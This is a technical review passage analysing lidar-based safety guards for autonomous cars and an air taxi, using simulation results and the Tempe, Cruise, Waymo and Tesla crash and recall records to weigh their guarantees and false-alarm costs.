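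The safe limit also assumes that the guard needs only 0.01 seconds to react. In the same experiments, obstacle detection took up to 0.038 seconds and the remaining steps up to 0.010. Those figures lower the limit to about 17.4 metres per second. Waiting a tenth of a second for the next lidar scan would lower it to about 16.7. The three slower test speeds are still below that, so the result still holds, but the published limit is slightly too high.

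Bansal and colleagues measured how the guard affected driving without an injected fault in a single scenario, with a vehicle in the next lane. The guard braked a little more than Apollo alone would have, but this had little effect on the car's speed. One scenario is not enough to estimate a false-alarm rate.

### Synergistic Simplex

The group's 2026 paper, *Synergistic Simplex*, gives figures for needless stops. The learned driver was TransFuser++, a neural network that turns camera images and lidar data into driving commands. It drove in the CARLA simulator in clear weather with no other traffic, and each route took about ten seconds.

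The researchers recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present, so the car drove as if it had seen nothing. They put the obstacle either in the car's lane or in the next lane, close to the car's lane. They compared the network driving alone, with the Perception Simplex guard, and with a new guard that also uses the network's estimate of where the lanes are.

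The new guard brakes hard for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything farther out. Each arrangement had ten runs with each obstacle position:

| Arrangement | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Collisions, obstacle in next lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
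| TransFuser++ alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| With Perception Simplex guard | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| With lane-aware guard | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

When the obstacle was in the next lane, the older guard stopped the car needlessly in nine runs out of ten and the lane-aware guard in three. The paper describes the lane-aware guard's emergency stops as rare cases in which the obstacle appeared to stick out slightly into the car's lane, but three in ten is not rare, although the researchers had deliberately chosen a difficult position. Routes completed with the lane-aware guard took 44 per cent longer than the unguarded driver's, partly because the unguarded driver exceeded the safe speed.

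The original Perception Simplex would probably stop less often than nine times in ten, because the 2022 design checked whether an obstacle could reach the car's planned path. The version in the 2026 comparison treats everything in view as if it were in the car's lane.

The samples are also small. Ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 26 per cent. Three needless stops in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. Repeating nearly the same scene ten times gives little evidence about other scenes. The experiment shows that the mechanism works, but not how reliable it is.

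The researchers also wanted the guard to help the learned system plan again. When the guard finds a missed obstacle, it sends the obstacle's position to the planner, which plans a new action. The guard brakes only if that action is still unsafe. TransFuser++ cannot accept such instructions, so the researchers tested this in another simulator, nuPlan, with a different planner. The car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs (74 per cent), because the planner sometimes began a lane change early enough to avoid an emergency stop. The researchers have not yet tried both additions in one driving system.

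### Why the guard may use lanes

A lidar can detect an object two metres to the left of the car's path, but not a painted line between the object and the path. *Synergistic Simplex* therefore has the guard take lane positions from the network. Safety standards normally bar a guard from relying on unverified machine learning, so the paper sets out when an exception is safe.

The argument uses a diagram in which an arrow from one function to another means that an error in the first can cause an error in the second. The guard may use the output of a function only if that function is independent of the learned obstacle detector, meaning that no chain of arrows links the two in either direction. This rules out functions that feed the detector, because a single fault could then defeat both the detector and the guard. The paper also excludes functions that use the detector's output, since these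 would create a loop that the analysis does not cover.

Three probabilities describe how errors spread:

- *f*<sub>1</sub>: a wrong lane estimate causes an accident directly, for instance by steering the car out of its lane.
- *f*<sub>2</sub>: a missed obstacle causes an accident if no guard intervenes.
- *f*<sub>3</sub>: a wrong lane estimate misleads the guard.

If the network misses an obstacle but gets the lanes right, the probability of an accident is zero with either guard. This is the theorem that permits independent inputs. If the network gets both wrong, the probabilities are

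older guard: f<sub>1</sub>

lane-aware guard: f<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>f<sub>3</sub> − f<sub>1</sub>f<sub>2</sub>f<sub>3</sub>

no guard: f<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub> − f<sub>1</sub>f<sub>2</sub>

Suppose *f*<sub>1</sub> is 0.1, *f*<sub>2</sub> is 0.9 and *f*<sub>3</sub> is 0.5. The probability of an accident is then 10 per cent with the older guard, about 51 per cent with the lane-aware guard and 91 per cent with no guard. *Synergistic Simplex* calls the added risk marginal, but that risk depends on *f*<sub>3</sub>, which the researchers did not measure. If every wrong lane estimate misled the guard, the car would be no safer than with no guard.

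### Whether the guarantee is unchanged

*Synergistic Simplex* says that using the lanes preserves Perception Simplex's guarantee exactly. Whether that is true depends on how one states the guarantee.

Suppose a van is parked in the car's lane. The network misses the van, and its lane estimate is a few metres off, so the van appears to be in the next lane. The older guard brakes, but the lane-aware guard only releases the throttle, and the car may hit the van.

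The paper responds that both guards guarantee safety only when obstacle detection is the sole fault, and here there are two faults. Worded that way, the guarantee is unchanged. But the safe-speed theorem for the older guard guarantees that the car will stop for any large enough stationary obstacle that the learned system misses, without requiring correct lanes, and the lane-aware guard has no such guarantee. The collision with the van is therefore a new failure mode, although the paper says that faulty lane detection introduces none.

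The paper also argues that a car needs correct lane estimates to drive safely anyway, just as it needs working brakes. But engineers can verify brakes by conventional methods, which do not yet work for neural networks. If the guard depends on lane detection, the decomposition rule in ISO 26262 would require the lane detector to meet the guard's integrity level too.

Lane keeping can also tolerate errors for longer than a guard can. The lane-keeping requirements from York allowed a large error for up to 143 frames, or almost five seconds at 30 frames a second. If a guard brakes one second too late at 60 kilometres an hour, the car hits the obstacle at about 55 kilometres an hour.

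The claim of independence is weaker still. The paper says that lane and obstacle detection are independent in TransFuser++ because neither uses the other's output. But the network computes both from the same camera images and lidar data, through shared internal layers. Glare or an unfamiliar scene could cause errors in those layers that spoil both outputs at once. The paper's rule forbids the guard from using the shared layers directly, because they are upstream of the obstacle detector, but those errors can still reach the guard through the lane estimate.

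A shared cause like this would make the two errors occur together more often than if they were independent. The researchers could not detect such a link in their experiments because they assumed correct lanes throughout.

Other designs differ in how much the guard relies on the learned system. In *InterFuserDVS* (2026), the emergency braking check uses the obstacles the network predicts, so it also misses any obstacle the network misses. The monitor in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) instead uses only lidar data, which it reduces to three distances, one straight ahead and one 45 degrees to each side.

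A guard can also use the car's planned path instead of the lanes. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) reports that a guard that checked a fixed box in front of the car braked needlessly for parked cars at the kerb and for oncoming traffic on bends. Checking only a corridor around the planned path removed these false alarms. This seems safer than relying on lane estimates, because the guard can verify that the car is following the path but has no comparable way to confirm a lane estimate.

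### Landing an air taxi

The same approach has fewer difficulties in a narrower task. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapts the guard for an air taxi that descends vertically. A lidar under the aircraft scans the space below. If the learned system misses an obstacle in the landing path and the guard detects it, the aircraft stops and hovers.

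The guard needs no information about lanes or the obstacle's class, because the aircraft should stop for anything solid beneath it. Stopping is also less dangerous than on a motorway, where another vehicle may be close behind. If the obstacle does not move, a remote operator has to help the aircraft land.

The simulated descents began at 100 metres, with no obstacle, an obstacle directly below, or an obstacle 2 or 3 metres to the side. The aircraft hovered above the obstacle when it was directly below or 2 metres to the side. It landed normally when the obstacle was 3 metres to the side, outside its path. It had no collisions.

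They also compared two ways of setting the safe speed. One assumed the worst case, with strong wind, a full load and two failed engines, in which the aircraft could slow its descent by only 1.34 metres per second squared. The other continually estimated the deceleration the aircraft could achieve, which averaged 4.25 metres per second squared. Using the estimate shortened the landing by 34.2 per cent. But a sudden gust or engine failure could reduce the aircraft's braking ability while it was still descending at the old limit, and the guarantee would not hold until it slowed down.

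The guarantee also covers only obstacles that are large enough. The beams are at least one degree apart in one direction, and the simplified bound requires two of them to hit the obstacle. At 20 metres, the obstacle must therefore measure at least 70 centimetres in each direction, which excludes overhead cables. The simulation did not include a learned system and treated every obstacle the guard found as one that such a system had missed.

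### Comparing obstacle guards with learned monitors

No published experiment seems to compare a lidar guard of this kind with a learned monitor on the same faults. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* gives a reason to run one. It argues that stopping a car for every object a laser senses is too conservative, because an emergency braking system should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow slightly for a moving vehicle. It recommends monitoring the learned pedestrian detector instead. But it also describes conflicting results for learned monitors, and cites a study in which several performed poorly despite good results in their original papers.

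*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) is the nearest comparison. It describes monitors that test whether a driving system's outputs are consistent, such as whether the lidar and camera detectors agree. The test results go to one of three kinds of algorithm: one that finds the smallest set of faults that explains them, one that calculates probabilities, and a neural network. In simulated failures of the Apollo driving system, some of the algorithms beat common baselines and gave enough warning to stop the car before an accident.

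This compares ways of interpreting the same tests, not a geometric guard with a learned one. Consistency tests also don't flag an error when the camera and lidar detectors both miss a person, because their lists still match.

Tests of learned monitors can at least show how many more false alarms a more cautious setting produces. *TRIM* (2026) monitors a lidar detector's internal activity over successive frames for signs that it is missing an object, and reports how many false alarms this raises at a range of detection rates. The Perception Simplex and *Synergistic Simplex* experiments report results for only one setting of each guard.

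Researchers could compare a lidar guard fairly with a learned monitor by running both through the same drives and faults, using the method in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. The paper's pedestrian test in CARLA replays a drive from the same starting conditions with and without the monitor, and measures availability cost as the difference in the number of frames during which the car keeps moving.

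### What injected faults leave out

Injecting a fault tests what happens *if* the learned system misses an obstacle. For large, stationary obstacles and speeds below the limit, the guards braked in time, without classifying anything, whenever the car could physically stop. This is good evidence that a guard can avoid an object without identifying it.

The researchers hid the obstacle from the learned system but left the guard's lidar data intact, and *Synergistic Simplex* assumes that every sensor works. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about how often the learned system will miss an obstacle, or whether the guard will miss the same ones. Littlewood and Rushby's calculation has a separate term for causes that make both systems fail, which this kind of experiment in effect sets to zero.

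The driving tests also provide little evidence about the false alarms that worry critics most, because the CARLA scenes had no snow, spray or litter. Every needless stop was for a solid object beside the car's lane.

The largest omission in both driving guarantees is that they cover only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. *Synergistic Simplex* argues that this is enough for motorways where a barrier separates oncoming traffic. But the limit in the Perception Simplex test was only 64 kilometres an hour, and vehicles on motorways change lanes.

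Suppose a car is travelling at 60 kilometres an hour and a van travelling in the same direction at 30 pulls into its lane 5 metres ahead. With half a second of delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car gains about 9 metres on the van before slowing to its speed, so it hits the van. While the van was in the next lane, the lane-aware guard would at most have released the throttle. This guard avoids needless stops by not braking for objects in the next lane, which is safe only if they stay there.

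A guard can measure movement without knowing an object's class. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a lidar guard that tracks objects in a corridor around the car's planned path. The guard estimates whether each object will still be in the way when the car arrives, and brakes if the danger persists over several scans. If an object is already close and blocks enough of the corridor, the guard brakes before it has estimated the object's speed.

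In simulated turns with a stationary obstacle at the corridor's outer edge, Pan and colleagues compared three shapes of corridor. Only the one that followed the full sweep of the car's body detected the obstacle every time and prevented every collision. They also simulated vehicles braking ahead and objects crossing from the side, which the Illinois experiments left out. But a guard that projects an object's current motion forward cannot anticipate that a child standing at the kerb may step into the road.

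Tests in simulated traffic can also show harms from braking that tests on an empty road would miss. In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026) added an emergency brake to a learned driver and tested it in 150 scenes without injecting any faults. Unlike an obstacle-only guard, the brake uses a neural network to look for seven classes, such as people, cars and bicycles. With the brake, the car caused a collision in 11 scenes on average, down from 34. However, in the first of two rounds, the number of scenes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind rose from 15 to 25. The researchers had tuned the brake on the same 150 scenes, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

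Hiratsuka and colleagues had narrowed the brake's corridor to 1.3 metres on either side of the planned path to prevent needless braking. In the first round, the car still caused collisions in 12 scenes. Six of those scenes involved obstacles about 2 metres to the side, which entered the corridor too late or not at all.

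## What crashes and recalls show about each kind of claim

Unlike tests with injected faults, crash investigations provide some evidence of how perception fails on real roads. Bansal and colleagues examined four fatal crashes involving automated vehicles and attributed each one to a failure to detect that an obstacle existed. The undetected obstacles in three of the crashes were a truck, a white semi-trailer and a crash attenuator (a cushion at the end of a road barrier). They write that in the fourth, the Tempe crash, unstable classifications led the system to ignore the pedestrian's existence. If they are right, a guard that checks only whether space is occupied could prevent some of the most serious failures.

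These four crashes are a small sample, selected because someone died in each. Bansal and colleagues left out several other deaths because no investigation reports were available. Accident reports also rarely include cases where a car brakes in time for an object it cannot identify, or avoids people because it recognises them. Investigations can therefore show how a failure happened, but not how common it is or which kind of guard would prevent the most harm.

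### Tempe: a detected person with no stable class

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents without assigning blame. Its account of the 2018 crash, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), relies on data that Uber supplied. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. It was travelling in the right-hand lane at about 71 kilometres an hour when a woman pushing a bicycle began to cross from the left, where there was no crosswalk. The system's idea of what she was kept changing:

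| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or nowhere, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
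| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Nowhere |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The system predicted an object's path from the usual goal of its class and its earlier positions. Whenever it reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, unknown objects had no goal, so the system expected them to stay still and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. For four seconds, it therefore expected her either to stand still or to travel along the next lane, although she was walking steadily across the road.

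Classifying her correctly might not have solved the problem either, because the system did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It could have predicted her path from her measured speed only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, and lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, when the car was about 100 metres away. The system tracked her until the collision, so its occupancy claim was correct for more than five seconds, but it did not recognise that she was about to enter the car's lane. This does not fit Bansal and colleagues' description of the crash as a failure to detect an obstacle.

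A system that did not classify objects might have done better. The road's dimensions suggest that she was walking at about 1.6 metres per second. If the software had compared her positions over one second and assumed that she would keep going, it could have predicted the collision about four seconds in advance. It would have needed to track her, by recognising that successive groups of reflections came from the same object, but not to classify her. Uber later changed its system to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's class changes.

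Prediction can also fail when the system's classification of an object doesn't change. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* concerns software from the robotaxi company Cruise that could wrongly predict how articulated vehicles would move. A guard that measured the space ahead would not depend on that prediction, but it might react later.

### What a guard without classes or tracking could have done

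When lidar first detected the woman, she was in the left-turn lanes and the car's own lane was empty. A guard that checked only the car's lane would have correctly let the car continue. It would have had reason to brake about 1.5 seconds before impact, when lidar showed her partly in that lane.

The recorded speeds imply that the car was then about 28 metres from the point of impact. With half a second of delay and braking at 7 metres per second squared, it would have needed about 37 metres to stop, so it would have hit her at about 41 kilometres an hour instead of 63. The police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9 metres per second squared, on that road. Braking that hard after the same delay would have reduced the impact speed to about 26 kilometres an hour.

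To stop the car completely with the gentler braking, the guard would have had to react about 2 seconds before impact. Given her walking speed, she and the bicycle were at most 0.8 metres outside the car's lane at that point. A guard that also checked a strip 0.8 metres wide on each side of the lane could have reacted in time without tracking her.

The lanes in Tempe were 4.1 metres wide, so a car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of the next lane would have been 1.1 metres from the line. The guard would not have braked for that car, but it would have braked for a truck 2.6 metres wide.

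A strip this narrow would have been enough only because of where the car hit her. The damage was just right of the centre of the car's front, so she had already crossed more than half of the car's width. If the left corner had hit her, she would have been about 1.2 metres farther out when the guard needed to react. The strip would have had to be 2 metres wide, and a guard checking a strip that wide would brake for nearly every car in the next lane.

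A late reaction might still have saved her life. The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever its driving system was in control. It did so partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and partly because the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of how the woman might have walked. Its emergency braking acted 1.4 seconds before impact, about when a guard watching only the lane could have acted. The car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to get across. In the other three, it hit her at less than 16 kilometres an hour.

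Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The emergency braking also relied on recognising pedestrians and cyclists. The result is therefore good evidence that braking this late can help, but not that a guard without classes would have detected her reliably. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, tested the same model of Volvo on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

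### A correct warning that the software did not act on

By 1.2 seconds before impact, Uber's system had correctly determined that something was in the car's path. It did not brake, because Uber had programmed it to wait one second in any emergency that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared. Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms. The wait gave the system time to check the hazard and the human operator time to take over.

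If maximum braking still could not prevent the crash after that second, the system would only sound a warning and slow the car gently, rather than brake hard to make the collision less severe. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as the system detected the danger, it would have hit her at about 28 kilometres an hour.

Even that would have required changing another setting, the system's limit of 5 metres per second cubed on how quickly braking could increase. Under that limit, full braking took 1.4 seconds to build up, which was longer than the time remaining.

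After the crash, Uber removed the one-second wait. It also raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, to 20 metres per second cubed, which shortens the build-up to about a third of a second. Uber reported that its cars braked hard for false emergencies no more often than before. But it was then testing them only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 miles per hour (40 km/h), so the result is weak evidence about false alarms at the speed of the Tempe crash.

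Uber also replayed the crash's sensor data through newer software. It reported that the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds, and began braking more than 4 seconds, before the original time of impact. This shows that the sensors had collected enough information to recognise the pedestrian in time. It is weak evidence that the software would handle other pedestrians equally well, because the developers already knew about this one.

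The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone as the probable cause, not machine perception, and listed Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. Uber had switched off the simpler automatic guard and was in effect relying on the operator to do its job.

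After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking active behind its own system, much like the layered guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

### San Francisco: when the class disappeared

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco. The collision threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then drove forward about 6 metres with her underneath. Cruise (2024) released an analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired. Much of the technical detail is blacked out, and Exponent relied on Cruise's data.

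Cruise's system had correctly classified her as a pedestrian while she was standing and walking. After the Nissan hit her, she tumbled over its hood and roof, and the system began to lose track of her class and position. It last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. At 0.25 seconds before impact, it ordered the robotaxi to brake and steer because it had detected "occupied space" ahead.

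This is direct evidence that a system can still make an occupancy claim when its class claim fails. A falling person may look nothing like the pedestrians in a training set, but still takes up space. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) lists the braking for an unidentified obstacle among the things that went right.

The car braked so late that it slowed by only about 0.8 kilometres an hour before hitting her at about 30 kilometres an hour. Exponent calculated that it could have avoided her only by requesting the brakes at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which was when she landed in its lane about 6.5 metres ahead. With a guard that took half a second to react and then braked at 7 metres per second squared, the car would still have hit her at about 21 kilometres an hour.

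To avoid hitting her, a guard with that delay would have had to act before she entered the lane. Koopman notes that 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them. The system did not consider that collision, because it was looking for conflicts with the robotaxi's own path. An obstacle-only guard would probably have ignored it as well. Anticipating what followed would have required predicting where one moving object might throw another.

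### The space under the car

The second injury raises a different problem. Just before impact, the robotaxi's own body hid all of the woman except her raised leg from the relevant lidar sensors. The system wrongly located her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact. It was therefore set to pull over instead of staying where it was, and the car began moving again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped.

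It needed to establish that the space under and just in front of the car was free. A guard that required positive evidence of free space would have kept the car from moving, because no lidar reflections came from there. But it would also have blocked the car after every ordinary stop, since lidar can never see under the car. To be useful, the guard would need another sensor or a memory of what had been in front of the car. If something was there just before the car stopped and has not come out, the guard can treat the space as still occupied. This again requires tracking but not classification.

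A simpler option is to keep the car still after any collision until a person has checked it. Koopman argues that in this situation the car should at least have needed approval from remote staff before moving. But a car with minor damage might block traffic while it waits, and Cruise's relations with San Francisco were already strained over cars that obstructed emergency crews and congested the streets.

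A check that did not involve perceiving the surroundings ended the dragging. One rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, so the system registered a problem with the car's motion and stopped the car. Koopman writes that the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 metres.

Exponent found no evidence of hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman sees this as a reason to look for functional insufficiencies, which ISO 21448 covers. These are limitations of a system that is working correctly, and a guard can have them too.

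Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 systems and says a software update would have kept the car stationary. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That tenfold range shows how little anyone can learn about frequency from a single crash.

The recall concerned what the car did after a collision, but NHTSA had also identified reports of Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks. Koopman found similar behaviour earlier in the San Francisco incident. The robotaxi accelerated from about 9 to 22 kilometres an hour while the woman was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time the car arrived.

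An obstacle-only guard would have allowed this, because at 22 kilometres an hour the car needed less than 6 metres to stop, and she was much farther away. But California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. To enforce that rule, a guard would need input identifying the object as a pedestrian.

### Chains and gates

Waymo's May 2025 recall more directly challenges obstacle-only guards. It covered the software of 1,212 robotaxis, which could drive into chains, gates and similar barriers. These objects occupy space, but they are so thin that they show the limits on how narrow an object lidar can detect.

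Suppose a chain 3 centimetres thick hangs across a driveway 20 metres ahead. If the rows of lidar beams are 0.32 degrees apart, as in the earlier illustration, they are about 11 centimetres apart at that distance. The beams may hit the chain at only a few points, where it sags across a row. A guard that ignores isolated reflections to avoid braking for snow could discard the few that come from the chain.

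In this case, a class claim can be more useful than an occupancy claim. A camera system that has learned what closed entrances look like could infer the chain from the posts at each end or a sign hanging in the middle. But Waymo's cars already combined cameras, radar and lidar with learned perception, so being able to make this inference in principle was not enough to prevent collisions. A collision also does not show whether the software missed the barrier or detected it but misjudged whether the car could pass.

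Engineers could record permanent gates on a map, as with lamp posts, and make the car stop at each one until it had strong evidence that the gate was open. This would not help with temporary chains.

### School buses and the limits of free space

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. The road beside the bus may be clear, so a guard could correctly report free space and still approve passing the bus, which would be illegal and dangerous.

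NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 into a Waymo robotaxi that had driven around a stopped school bus, past the extended stop arm, with no safety operator in the car. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA considered it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes the subject of the investigation as the system's performance around school buses and its ability to follow the laws about them, a broader question than whether it can detect a bus.

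The recall that followed supports this distinction. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus could drive on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Because these cars had begun to respond correctly, checking that the software had detected the bus would not have been enough. The guard would also have needed to check the signals and keep the car stopped until the lights were off and the arm was in.

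A car that brakes only when a child appears may not stop in time. Suppose it passes a bus at 30 kilometres an hour and a child steps out from behind the bus, 5 metres ahead. After a half-second delay, the car has less than a metre left to brake and hits the child at about 27 kilometres an hour. The law prevents this by requiring the car to stop before anyone can see whether a child is there.

The trigger for the legal duty is fairly clear, unlike the definition of "pedestrian", because the signals are either on or off. They are harder for an assured guard to detect, because a camera must find the lights and the arm in sunlight, rain or traffic, and tell the lights apart from other red lights. Authorities could avoid much of this difficulty by fitting buses with radio transmitters that send a message when the signals are on. The guard could then check the message with conventional software,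 although it would need a safe response for a bus whose transmitter had failed.

The incidents continued after Waymo's first attempts to correct the problem. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses. Five of them happened after a 5 November letter in which Waymo reassured the district about software updates.

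That count alone does not show that the new software failed, because some cars may not have received it yet. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the repair ran from 5 to 17 November and that Austin officials identified at least three later incidents. These incidents are stronger evidence that the repair was incomplete.

The NTSB is investigating another incident, in Austin on 12 January 2026, along with similar ones there. It happened about a month after Waymo notified NHTSA of the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, so the incident might involve the original fault, a different fault or a mistake by someone assisting the car.

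### Braking when nothing is there

Official records contain much less detail about needless braking than about fatal crashes. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y after receiving 354 complaints. The investigation covered about 416,000 cars, roughly 1,200 for every complaint.

The number of reports is not a false-alarm rate, because many drivers who experience needless braking never report it, some who do may have overlooked a real hazard, and the number doesn't account for how far the cars had travelled. Still, it shows that needless braking is common enough for drivers to notice and for regulators to investigate. The problem may matter more if regulators enforce the US rule requiring emergency braking on new cars.

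The complaints are also weak evidence against obstacle-only guards in particular, because Tesla's driver assistance relied heavily on cameras and neural networks. If anything, they show that learned perception does not eliminate false alarms.

Uber's records illustrate why designers worry about needless braking. Between September 2016 and March 2018, the company's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, not counting the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. The NTSB does not break these 25 down by cause, so some may have followed ordinary stops at traffic lights and others needless braking.

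Companies could compare an obstacle-only guard with a learned one on real roads without risking needless stops. They could run both in the background, record when each would have braked and check each case afterwards.
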